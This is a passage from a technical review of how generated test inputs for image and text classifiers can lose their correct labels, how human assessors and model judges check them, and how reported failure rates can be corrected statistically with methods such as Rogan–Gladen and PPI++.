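Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, while ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Vectors near the average produce images that look more typical of their class but vary less.

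The researchers collected 25 failing tests for each setting after an automatic screen had removed images that differed too much from their source. Two assessors then saw each image with its source class and said whether the image was a valid example of that class. This question combines validity and label preservation, because a "no" can mean either that the image is unreadable or that it shows something else.

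On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of the 25 images (44%) without truncation, 20 (80%) at ψ = 0.6 and 17 (68%) at ψ = 0.5. The rate without truncation happens to match the GAN's rate in the earlier comparison, where 42 of 96 reported failures on MNIST passed both checks with the larger step. Depending on the setting, the assessors accepted 52% to 68% of images on CIFAR-10 and 88% to 100% on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

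Truncation probably helps on MNIST, since a rise from 11 to 20 would be unusual by chance. The choice between ψ = 0.6 and 0.5 depends on three images. The assessors knew which class to look for and settled disagreements by discussion, so these rates may be higher than independent labelling would give. Truncation also made the accepted MNIST images less varied, with the average measured difference between them about a fifth lower at ψ = 0.6 than without truncation.

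Weissl and colleagues treat uncertainty more carefully in their evaluation of HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool described above. Their evaluators judge whether each image still shows the original class and can answer "unsure". The researchers measure the share of unsure answers separately and call it the ambiguity score, whereas the two crowd studies either drop doubtful images or group them with the invalid ones.

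Another way to handle label changes is to relabel generated inputs whose correct label may have changed. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present Detect, a tool that alters one visual feature of an image at a time. They call a feature task-relevant if changing it alone can change the image's correct label, and task-irrelevant otherwise. For a classifier that detects glasses, the glasses are relevant, while eyebrows, facial expression and sunlight are not. If an irrelevant feature strongly affects the classifier's score, Detect reports that the classifier wrongly relies on that feature. If the feature is relevant, Detect searches for the point at which the classifier's output changes, then gets a new label for the image from a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures.

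Detect doesn't require the seed's label to stay correct when a relevant feature changes. It still depends on changes to irrelevant features leaving the label correct, just as other generators depend on small changes doing so. Separating features is also difficult. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no current generator does it perfectly and that, for example, adding glasses to a face may also alter the eyebrows slightly. They classify a change as relevant whenever it clearly affects a relevant feature, and ignore minor side effects.

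### Text

Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so label errors are a serious problem for text generators too. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) measured how often four word-replacement tools caused these errors. They tested classifiers for three tasks: deciding whether a review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The tools produced 8,000 tests from five datasets, of which 3,262 were reported as failures.

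The researchers drew 100 reported failures at random from each dataset and had three people judge each one. All the judges had a university degree and English as their first language. They did the classifier's task and rated how natural the text was and how closely its meaning matched the original, both on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers used the majority's answer to the task as the correct label.

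By this measure, 44% of the reported failures were false alarms. The meaning had changed in 71%, 57% did not read naturally, and only 15% had neither problem. In one example, a tool changed "frustrating patchwork" to "sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept the label "unfavourable". A classifier that outputs "favourable" for the new sentence is right, but the test reports a failure.

An input's meaning can change without changing its label. The gap between 71% and 44% implies that at least 27% of the reported failures had changed in meaning but kept their label. For example, if the tool edits a review to say that the reviewer enjoyed a film at a cinema instead of at home, the review is still favourable. The same edit could change the label for a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another.

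The 44% is slightly higher than the share of false alarms as defined here. Huang and colleagues counted a false alarm whenever people disagreed with the expected label. This is correct when there are only two labels, because a classifier whose output differs from a wrong expected label must be right. But two of the five datasets had three labels, so the classifier's output could differ from the wrong expected label and still be wrong.

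The rate is also specific to its time and tools. Huang and colleagues chose word-replacement tools partly because these were known to produce more low-quality tests than other kinds. Current language models can rewrite whole sentences, so a 2022 rate for word replacement does not predict how often their rewrites keep the label.

Another kind of generator from the same period reportedly did much better. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, present NLPLego, which reduces a sentence to its basic structure and then puts optional phrases back one at a time, sometimes altered. It checks the results against a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, the rule might be that two equivalent questions remain equivalent when the same phrase is added to both.

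Ji and colleagues claim that about 95.7% of the failures NLPLego reported were genuine, averaged over three tasks. This is higher than the 56% implied by the earlier study, probably in part because adding an optional phrase is less likely than replacing a word to reverse a sentence's meaning. An added phrase can still do so. Adding "until the chef left" to "the food was excellent" turns praise into something closer to a complaint. The average also weights the three tasks equally, although nearly all the reported failures (261,879) came from the task of comparing questions. The claimed precision for that task was 92.7%, which leaves about 19,000 false alarms.

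## Checking labels with people and with models

The rates in the previous section came from questionnaires, so they depend partly on how the researchers asked. The result can change with the question, the answers offered, the method for excluding careless assessors, the number of people who look at each input, and the rule for resolving disagreements.

### Questions and answer options

Riccio and Tonella had assessors pick a class from a list, whereas Merabishvili and colleagues named the source class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it. Naming the class makes a "yes" more likely, so the generator looks better at preserving labels. If a digit generated from a 5 lies halfway between a 5 and a 6, an assessor asked "Is this a 5?" can reasonably say yes, but one who has to pick from the ten digits will choose 6 about half the time.

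Assessors can choose from a full list of ten classes but not from ImageNet's thousand, so researchers shorten the list. Riccio and Tonella listed two classes and two "other" answers, and their assessors placed 25 of the 26 valid images made with BigGAN in the pizza class. Maryam and colleagues also made pizzas with BigGAN but listed nine classes, and their assessors saw a pizza in only 80 of 163 valid images, or 49%. The shorter list probably explains some of the gap, because an assessor who sees a vaguely round dish is more likely to call it a pizza if the list names no other food. It explains at most part of the gap, since the studies also used different classifiers and search programs.

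A short list does help with the tester's main question, which is whether the classifier's output was correct. An assessor who picks that output from the list identifies a false alarm directly. The answer "another real-world object" is harder to interpret. If the object belongs to one of ImageNet's other 998 classes, the image is valid and the classifier was wrong, but if ImageNet has no class for the object, the image is invalid.

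### Attention checks and the number of assessors

Crowd workers earn more per hour if they answer faster, and some click without looking. Riccio and Tonella put one image with an obvious answer into every survey and accepted only surveys that got it right. They also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier work. One obvious question catches most random clicking on digits, where a guess among eleven options is right about 9% of the time, but with four options a guess is right 25% of the time. An easy question can't catch workers who look properly at clear images but rush the difficult ones that the survey is meant to check.

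Asking more people reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose each assessor has a 90% chance of choosing the correct one of two labels, independently of the others. Two assessors then agree on the correct label for 81% of images, agree on the wrong one for 1%, and disagree on 18%. If the tester discards the disputed images, almost 99% of the remaining labels are correct. A majority vote of three assessors labels every image and is correct 97% of the time.

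A majority vote works less well for unclear images. If 60% of people read an image as a 5 and 40% as a 6, a majority of three assessors will choose 5 in about 65% of cases and 6 in the rest. Either way, the tester records a single digit, and the record doesn't show that the image was unclear.

In their study of generated sentences, Huang and colleagues used three assessors per question, at a cost of £300 for 500 tests. The assessors also rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 5. Two people with experience in language research then re-examined 21 tests that the assessors had rated above 3.5 for difficulty or given three different labels. They re-examined another 66 in which the assessors had changed the label but rated the meaning as nearly the same as the original.

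Rechecking suspicious answers is sensible, but choosing them by their outcome can bias the result. All 66 of those tests had been counted as label changes, so rechecking them could lower the number of false alarms but not raise it. Rechecking a random sample of the tests counted as unchanged would have shown whether any of their labels had in fact changed.

Agreement among the assessors was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

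κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When two labels are equally common, two assessors would agree on 50% of tests by chance, so a kappa of 0.76 means that they agree on about 88%. Kappa measures only whether assessors give the same answer, so it is high even if the list of options leads everyone to the same wrong label.

### What happens to disputed images

A search for failures tends to produce images whose labels people dispute, and discarding them can do harm because they differ from the other images. Many searches stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, so the resulting image is close to the classifier's border between two classes. If people would draw that border in roughly the same place, they will also find the image hard to label.

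Leaving out disputed images can have a large effect on published validity rates. Sinvad's published rate on ImageNet is 60%, which is six of the ten images on which the assessors agreed. They disagreed on another ten. If all the disputed images were invalid, the rate would be 30%, and if all were valid, it would be 80%. Readers need the number of disputed images, as well as the published rate, to work out this range.

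Researchers can also leave out difficult images before the survey begins. Aghababaeyan and colleagues generated tests for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but had people check validity only on MNIST, because CIFAR-10's small colour photographs were much harder to label. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but the human evidence covers only the dataset that is easier to label, and the rate of valid images on CIFAR-10 could be quite different.

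### Inputs with no single correct label

Assessors can disagree about an image for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some assessors may miss the correct label, as when someone who knows little about dogs confuses two similar breeds. A specialist, a reference picture or more time will usually settle the matter. But well-informed people may also continue to disagree because the image fits more than one class. A digit may look halfway between a 5 and a 6, or a photograph may show a dog on a sofa when both "dog" and "sofa" are on the list of labels. Adding assessors will not resolve this kind of disagreement, because the image has no single correct label.

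The usual definition of a valid input excludes the halfway digit, since people cannot confidently place it in a class. Riccio and Tonella's procedure can still accept it, because an image counts as valid even if one assessor reads it as a 3 and the other as an 8. People can confidently name everything in the photograph of the dog, but it is hard to label because the task allows only one answer.

One remedy is to accept several labels. Let A(x) be the set of labels that are correct for x. The test then fails only if f(x) is outside A(x), so a classifier that outputs either "dog" or "sofa" passes. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, used this rule to test vision-language models, which take an image and a text and return an answer. In one task, the models answered questions about photographs from a public collection in which ten people had answered each question. The test accepted every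 answer that at least four of the ten people had given, so each question had at most two accepted answers.

On this task, 6.4% of the changed outputs were still among the accepted answers. A tester who counted every changed output as a failure would have wrongly included these. Of the outputs outside the accepted set, 3.2% were also correct, usually because the model had used a synonym, so a fixed set of answers can still be too small. The accepted answers were also those for the seed, and altering the image or the question may change which answers are correct.

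A tester can keep more information by recording how many people chose each label. If 11 of 20 people read an image as a 5 and nine read it as a 6, its label distribution is 55% for 5 and 45% for 6. An output of 8 is then clearly wrong, an output of 6 is defensible, and a classifier that reports 99% confidence in either 5 or 6 is overconfident. However, collecting enough labels is expensive. Even with 20 assessors, the 55% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the two assessors per image in the crowd studies are too few to give a useful distribution.

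The easiest remedy is to report "disputed" as a separate result, alongside "label kept", "label changed" and "invalid". Weissl and colleagues' ambiguity score does something similar. A tester who only needs one proven error can ignore the disputed images, but someone comparing two generators needs to count them, because otherwise a generator that makes many unclear images will look as good as one that makes few.

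### Automatic checks of meaning

Human checks are too slow for generators that report tens of thousands of failures, so researchers have looked for programs that estimate whether a change has altered the correct label. For text, these programs usually check whether the new sentence means the same as the old one.

Duan and colleagues checked whether rewritten texts kept their meaning by using a language model trained to recognise entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Two women play tennis on a blue court" entails "Two women play tennis", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because the court could be green. Sentences with the same meaning entail each other, so the program kept a rewrite only if the model gave entailment a probability of at least 0.80 in both directions. In a sample of 3,000 rewrites, the original answer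 was still correct for 78.8% of them, and for 93.1% of those that passed the filter. The filter also rejected about one in six good rewrites. These figures come from comparing the filter with another model, not with people.

An entailment check applies to the sentence as a whole. AEON, the tool for which Huang and colleagues ran their study, instead gives each test a score that emphasizes the words that changed. Ordinary similarity measures do badly because a generated sentence usually differs from its seed by only one or two words, and the many identical words hide the difference. Comparing only the changed words does not work either, because whether they mean the same thing can depend on the rest of the sentence. "Charged" and "indicted" are near-synonyms in a report about a crime, but not in a question about leaving a phone plugged in after it is "100% charged".

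AEON calculates its score in four steps:

1. It splits both texts into words and finds the positions at which they differ.
2. A language model, BERT, converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words.
3. For each difference, AEON takes the changed word with two words on either side and measures how similar this window is in the two texts. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
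4. It measures the similarity of the two complete texts in the same way.

If m is the lowest similarity of any window, a the average over all windows, and w the similarity of the complete texts, the score is

S = 0.1m + 0.2a + 0.7w.

Suppose one word changes in a long review, and similarity is 0.95 for the complete texts but only 0.60 for the window. With a single window, m and a are both 0.60, so S = 0.18 + 0.665 = 0.845. Huang and colleagues required at least 0.87 for reviews, so AEON would reject this test, although the complete texts look almost identical. In a real case, a tool changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece", and AEON scored the pair 0.58.

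The threshold was higher for the other tasks, at 0.90 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and 0.91 for comparing two questions. Small changes of meaning, such as changing where a film is watched from home to a cinema, are more likely to change the label in those tasks.

Huang and colleagues compared AEON's scores with the assessors' ratings of how closely each new text matched the original. One of their measures, AUC, is the chance that AEON gives a better score to a text people consider unchanged in meaning than to one they consider changed. Guessing would give 0.5. AEON reached 0.82 and 0.84 on the two sets of reviews, 0.70 and 0.75 on the two sets of sentence pairs, and only 0.63 on pairs of questions.

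On the pairs of questions, a much cruder measure had an AUC of 0.76, compared with AEON's 0.63. It counts the neurons that are among the most active for the new text but were not for the original. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 between AEON's scores and the human ratings for these questions. A correlation that high between individual scores would normally come with an AUC well above 0.63, so they probably calculated it on averages over groups of tests. The AUC is the better guide to how AEON will do on a single test.

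The filter helps but does not replace a human check. Keeping only tests that passed both this threshold and a separate one for natural language reduced the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26%.

### A model as judge

A vision-language model can judge labels more directly, by examining the altered input and deciding whether the old answer still applies. Duan and colleagues' testing tool, VLTest, relies on such a judge. The tested models had to decide whether a caption matches an image, decide whether a statement about two images is true, or answer a question about an image. VLTest alters the image, the text or both. Whenever the tested model's answer falls outside the set of accepted answers, VLTest passes the input to the judge, Llama-4-Maverick.

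In the first call, the judge receives the seed, its accepted answers and the altered input, but not the tested model's output. It returns "preserved" if the altered input makes sense and the seed's answer is still correct, "changed" if the correct answer is now different, and "invalid" if the input no longer makes sense for the task. It can also abstain. In the second call, the judge also receives the output and decides whether the output is correct. VLTest confirms a failure only if the verdicts are "preserved" and "incorrect".

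In one test, VLTest changed the shading of some doughnuts in a photograph and reworded the question about their colour. The tested model answered "brown" for the original photograph and question, and "yellow" for the altered versions. Showing the judge the second answer might have led it to find a yellow tint in the new photograph. Withholding the answer prevents that bias.

The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 changed answers as failures. It decided that the correct answer had changed in 14.8%, rejected the case as invalid or abstained in 2.1%, and accepted the model's answer in the remaining 1.4%. The task with two images had the lowest confirmation rate for altered texts, about 77%, because its statements often depend on a number or on a word such as "all", which a rewrite can easily change.

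Checking each alteration separately would have missed some label changes. When VLTest altered both the image and the text, the combination changed the correct answer in 8.3% of cases even though neither alteration did so alone. For example, the answer to "Is the ball red?" may still be "yes" if the ball becomes slightly more orange or if the question says "crimson" instead of "red", but become "no" if both changes are made.

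### How well the judge agrees with people

Nine computer science students who had not worked on the tool labelled a sample of the inputs the judge had assessed. Two students labelled each input independently, a third labelled it if they disagreed, and the researchers counted the input as rejected if no two agreed. The students decided on the expected answer before they saw the tested model's output, and they did not know the judge's verdict or which method had produced the input. Their agreement on the expected answer, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82. As with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

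The students agreed with 92% of the confirmed failures for captions, 89% for statements about two images and 94% for questions. The samples were small, so the 89% has a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 97%. The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they saw, which means the judge also discards some true failures.

If about 92% of the confirmed failures and 10% of the rejected ones are real, then roughly 77% of all the changed answers are real failures. A judge that confirmed everything would therefore be right about 77% of the time, which is the fair baseline for the 92%. The actual judge clearly improves on that baseline, but by less than the 92% suggests by itself.

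Giving the judge the seed's answer makes its task easier, since it only has to check whether something important has changed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may also bias the judge towards "preserved", and some of the mistakes the students found were cases where the judge had missed a change in the correct answer. The students followed the same two steps as the judge, and if the seed's answer influenced them too, their agreement with the judge would hide part of this bias.

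The judge's two verdicts also sometimes contradicted each other. In 2.8% of the cases in which VLTest had altered both the image and the text, the judge marked the seed's answer as still correct for an input with only one of the alterations, then marked the tested model wrong for giving that answer. At least one of the two verdicts must be mistaken. A tester can count such contradictions without human labels, but the count misses errors that don't produce a contradiction.

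### Whether the judge is independent

While a judge's random mistakes add noise, mistakes it shares with the classifier hide the faults a tester is looking for. Suppose both have learned to label any palace under a cloudy sky as a castle. When a test adds clouds to an image of a palace, the judge will classify the change as one that alters the correct label, and the test procedure will discard a true failure.

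A judge that makes the same mistakes as the image generator can confirm failures that aren't real. If both confuse the same two species of shark, the judge will approve the wrong label, and a classifier that names the species correctly will be marked wrong.

Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the tested models. For the filters that compare images, they avoided a widely used image-processing component because two of the tested models contain versions of it. These steps remove some obvious links to the tested models, but models from different companies can still learn from the same web pages and photographs. Duan and colleagues note that both the judge and the tested models may have seen the public seed images during training.

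The students labeled failures of models that were each trained for a single task. VLTest also tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose abilities and probably training data are more like the judge's. The agreement of about 92% may not hold for failures of these models, so a tester who relies on a model judge should repeat the human check for each new kind of model tested.

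Keeping only the verdicts that two judges agree on helps less than it seems to if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges answer yes or no, and each gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs on which both judges are wrong | How often they agree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% (partly shared errors) | 90% | 5.6% |
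| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

As the judges share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreed verdicts become less reliable. A high agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether two models are both accurate or both make the same mistakes.

Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes requires inputs whose labels people have already settled. If each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 such inputs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about ten. If both are wrong on 50, the second model's agreement adds much less evidence that a label is correct than it would if the errors were independent. Some of the overlap may come from inputs that are difficult for every model rather than from shared training data, but it weakens the evidence either way. The settled inputs should also come from the generator in use, since two models that rarely make the same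 mistake on ordinary photographs may do so often on images that a search has pushed to the border between two classes.

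## What wrong labels do to a failure rate, and how to correct it

Wrong expected labels make tests report failures that never happened and miss some that did. If a classifier is seldom wrong, the false alarms usually outnumber the missed failures, so the reported failure rate is too high. Testers can correct the rate by having people check a sample of the tests, though the corrected rate can be very imprecise.

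### The reported rate

Let θ be the true failure rate, the share of tests on which the classifier is wrong. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of these true failures that the test procedure reports, and the specificity q₀ is the share of correct outputs that it reports as correct. True failures contribute q₁θ to the reported rate. Correct outputs make up 1 − θ of the tests, and the procedure wrongly reports a share 1 − q₀ of them. The reported rate is therefore

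p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of 1,000 tests, and q₁ and q₀ are both 95%. The procedure reports 19 of the 20 true failures, but it also reports 49 of the 980 correct outputs as failures. The reported failure rate is therefore 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. False alarms make up 72% of the reports, even though the procedure handles 95% of tests correctly, because there are 49 times as many correct outputs as true failures.

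The bias changes direction when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that p is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. With equal sensitivity and specificity, this threshold is 50%. If both are 95%, a classifier that fails on 80% of tests would have a reported failure rate of 77%.

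Label errors also make classifiers look more alike. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for classifiers A and B, the formula gives

p_A − p_B = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B).

The factor in the first bracket is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect procedure and 0 for one whose reports are unrelated to the truth. With J = 0.9, classifiers that actually fail on 2% and 1% of tests have reported failure rates of 6.8% and 5.9%. The reported rates rank the classifiers correctly, but the first appears to make only 15% more errors than the second when it actually makes twice as many.

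When a generated image inherits its seed's label, the procedure can raise a false alarm or miss a failure only if the image has changed class. The formula doesn't cover invalid images, so a tester has to remove them or count them separately.

### Label errors in ordinary test sets

Test sets that people collected and labelled by hand contain wrong labels too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program compared each label with a trained classifier's predictions and flagged the examples where the two conflicted most. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. Each worker chose the original label, the classifier's suggestion,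 both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only the examples that the program had flagged. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet that included unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true share for ImageNet was closer to 20%.

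Even a very low rate of label errors matters when classifiers are nearly perfect. MNIST's label error rate of 0.15% means that 15 of its 10,000 test images are mislabeled. The best current methods' predictions differ from the labels on about 13 of those 10,000 images, so wrong labels could account for much of their measured error.

Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers largely unchanged, but the ranking almost reversed on only the images whose labels were corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large classifier, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large classifiers learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. Their wrong answers then match the wrong labels and count as correct. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger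 ResNet-50 overall if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%.

The reversal is probably partly due to how the researchers chose the images. They used ResNet-50's predictions to flag labels and suggest replacements, and an image entered the corrected set only if most workers accepted the suggestion. This favours classifiers that make similar predictions to ResNet-50, which rose to second place. Large classifiers plausibly do reproduce label errors more often, but the ranks of 29th and first may exaggerate the difference.

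### How a search selects label changes

The label errors in ImageNet existed before anyone tested a classifier on it. A search for failures creates new label errors, and it is biased toward those that produce false alarms, because one way to change a classifier's output is to alter the image so that it belongs to another class. This works more reliably the more accurate the classifier is.

Suppose we run a search from each of many seeds until the output changes or the budget runs out. A share a of the searches end at a true failure, and a share b end at an image whose true class has changed and which the classifier labels correctly. The reported rate is a + b, and the share of reports that are true failures is a/(a + b). This is the earlier formula with a sensitivity of 100%, θ = a and (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = b. The table shows how the results change if b stays at 4% while the classifier improves.

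| True failures (a) | Reported failures (a + b) | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 67% |
| 4% | 8% | 50% |
| 2% | 6% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0% | 4% | 0% |

A classifier with a true failure rate of 8% fails eight times as often as one with a true rate of 1%, but their reported rates of 12% and 5% differ only by a factor of 2.4. A developer who removed seven-eighths of a classifier's errors would therefore see the reported rate fall by only 58%. For a perfect classifier, the search would still report failures for 4% of seeds, all of them false alarms.

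Holding b constant probably understates the problem. When a search finds no true failure near the seed, it continues and has more time to reach another class. With a large enough budget, it may report a failure from every seed, whatever the classifier. Maryam and colleagues' search on MNIST with the variational autoencoder reached this point. It reported 99 failures, of which people confirmed 36. A better classifier could have had the same 99 reported failures but fewer confirmed ones.

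An earlier experiment supports this prediction. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus, the generator that edits vector drawings of digits. It looks for pairs of similar images, one that the classifier labels correctly and one that it gets wrong according to the seed's label. They trained two versions of the same digit classifier, using settings that differed only in learning rate. One labelled 99.11% of MNIST's test images correctly and the other 84.34%.

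For each classifier, they took 90 images from the failing side of the pairs, nine for each digit, and had one crowd worker name the digit in each. The workers named the seed's digit in 69 of the 90 images (77%) for the more accurate classifier, and in a larger share for the less accurate one. Riccio and Tonella saw the same pattern in programs that steered a simulated car. The well-trained program left its lane almost only on roads with bends too tight for American highway guidelines, while the poorly trained program failed on many ordinary roads.

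The researchers chose images at a range of distances from a standard printed digit, so the 77% is not an estimate for all the failures DeepJanus finds. The workers also had to pick a digit from 0 to 9, so the other 21 images may include illegible ones as well as ones that had become another digit. But the researchers used the same procedure for both classifiers, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentage.

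Riccio and Tonella use this effect to judge quality. They consider a classifier adequate if it starts to fail only where images stop being valid. They also measure the average distance from the failing images to the standard printed digit, and found that it was larger for the more accurate classifier. Both measures make more sense than comparing counts of reported failures. Calculating the average distance requires no human labels, but the result is only as reliable as the metric used, and pixel distance is a poor guide to whether a digit has changed class.

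### Failures that the test misses

If a generated image no longer belongs to its seed's class but the classifier still gives it the seed's label, the test passes although the classifier is wrong. A search for changed outputs doesn't keep such images, so these errors never appear in its list of failures.

The 100 blended MNIST digits of Tramèr and colleagues show how many errors this can hide. The classifier proven to resist such changes matched the seed's label on 96 of the images but people's label on only about 60, so it was wrong on about 40. A test that used the seed's label would report four failures and miss at least 36 of the roughly 40 errors. Its sensitivity on these images would be at most about 10%, and its reported failure rate of 4% would be about a tenth of the true rate.

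These images are an extreme case, since the researchers made them to change the class, but the problem can also affect ordinary development. Developers often retrain a classifier to give the same output when an image changes by less than some limit. This lowers the reported failure rate in any test with the same limit. But if the limit is loose enough for some images to change class, the classifier also learns to ignore real differences between classes, and the test counts the resulting errors as successes.

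Testers can find missed failures only by having people label tests that passed. The two crowd studies of image generators, by Riccio and Tonella and by Maryam and colleagues, had people label only the reported failures, so their results show what share of those failures were real but not how many the tests missed.

If people check samples of both reported failures and passed tests, there is a simple way to combine the results. Let v be the share of reported failures that are real and u the share of passed tests on which the classifier was in fact wrong. Then

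θ = vp + u(1 − p).

In the 1,000-test example, v is 19/68, about 28%, and u is 1/932, about 0.1%. The two terms are 1.9% and 0.1%, which add up to the true failure rate of 2%. Checking only the reported failures gives the first term, which is a lower bound on that rate. To find the rest, people would have to check more than 900 passed tests, on average, for each missed failure.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

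Testers who know the sensitivity and specificity can also work backwards from the reported rate. Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges, estimating q₁ and q₀ from a sample of judged answers that people have labelled. For generated tests, people would label a random sample of all tests, with the precautions described in the previous section. The sample has to include more than reported failures, because the number of correct outputs the procedure left unreported cannot be estimated from those alone.

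With the true values from the example, the correction gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.02, the true failure rate. If q₀ is estimated from the checked sample as 93% instead of 95%, the correction gives (0.068 + 0.93 − 1)/0.88, or about −0.2%, which is impossible for a failure rate. If the estimate is 97%, the correction gives 4.1%, about double the true rate. The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is below 1 − q₀, the estimated share of correct outputs that are wrongly counted as failures.

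Errors of this size are easy to make. With 100 correct outputs in the checked sample, an estimate of 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of unchecked tests, m₀ the number of correct outputs in the checked sample, and m₁ the number of true failures in it. Generating more tests reduces only the first term. The other two depend on how many tests people have checked, so a tester who generates a million images and checks 100 still has an imprecise estimate. The denominator is J squared, so for a procedure with J = 0.2 the variance is 25 times the numerator.

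When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity, q₀, changes the corrected rate much more than an equal error in q₁. The ratio of the two effects is (1 − θ)/θ, which is 49 when the true failure rate θ is 2%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same ratio for a related method. They point out that failures are usually rare for modern language models, and the same is true of accurate classifiers.

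Correcting the rate is still much better than leaving it uncorrected when the checked sample is large enough. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, using 1,000 unchecked and 200 checked answers. The usual 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, θ, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

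A tester with a fixed budget for human labels could also estimate θ from the human-labelled tests alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than this direct labelling. With q₀ = q₁ = 95% and a very large number of unchecked tests, the true failure rate must be between about 6% and 94%, so direct labelling is more precise at a rate of 2%. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. None was accurate enough there for the correction to beat direct labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

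### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods corrects the reported rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. One of them, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the reported rate in the unchecked tests and subtracts the average error of the reports in a checked sample. Suppose the procedure reports 34 failures in a sample of 500 tests, and people check all 500 and find that the classifier was wrong on 10. The reported rate in this sample is 6.8% and the true rate is 2%, so the reported rate is 4.8 percentage points too high. If the procedure reports failures in 7.0% of 20,000 unchecked tests, subtracting 4.8 points gives a PPI estimate of 2.2%.

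A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

θ̂ = (true rate in the checked sample) + λ × (reported rate in the unchecked tests − reported rate in the checked sample).

The weight λ determines how much the automatic reports count. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the same as PPI. The best weight depends on how well the reports predict true failures. In the 2% example it is about 0.28, because most reports are false alarms. With that weight, the estimate from the 500 checked tests is 2% plus 0.28 × 0.2 percentage points, or about 2.06%.

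Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods mathematically in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a higher variance than PPI unless the reports are perfect. They also prove that, when there are only two outcomes, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance any standard method can reach. Their formulas give the number of tests people would have to check in the 2% example to get a standard error of half a percentage point, assuming an unlimited supply of unchecked tests.

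| Method | Tests people must check |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 780 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,350 |
| PPI | 1,910 |
| PPI++ | 590 |

Rogan–Gladen and PPI both need more human labels than a method that ignores the automatic reports, and PPI++ needs only about a quarter fewer than that method. This shows that even reports that are right 95% of the time provide little information about a failure rate when failures are rare.

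The differences were also large on real data. Chen and colleagues used two language models to judge which of two chatbots' answers people had preferred in Chatbot Arena. Each of three comparisons had 414 to 494 human preferences, and the researchers treated a random 10% of these as the checked sample. They estimated the share of preferences that one chatbot won. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

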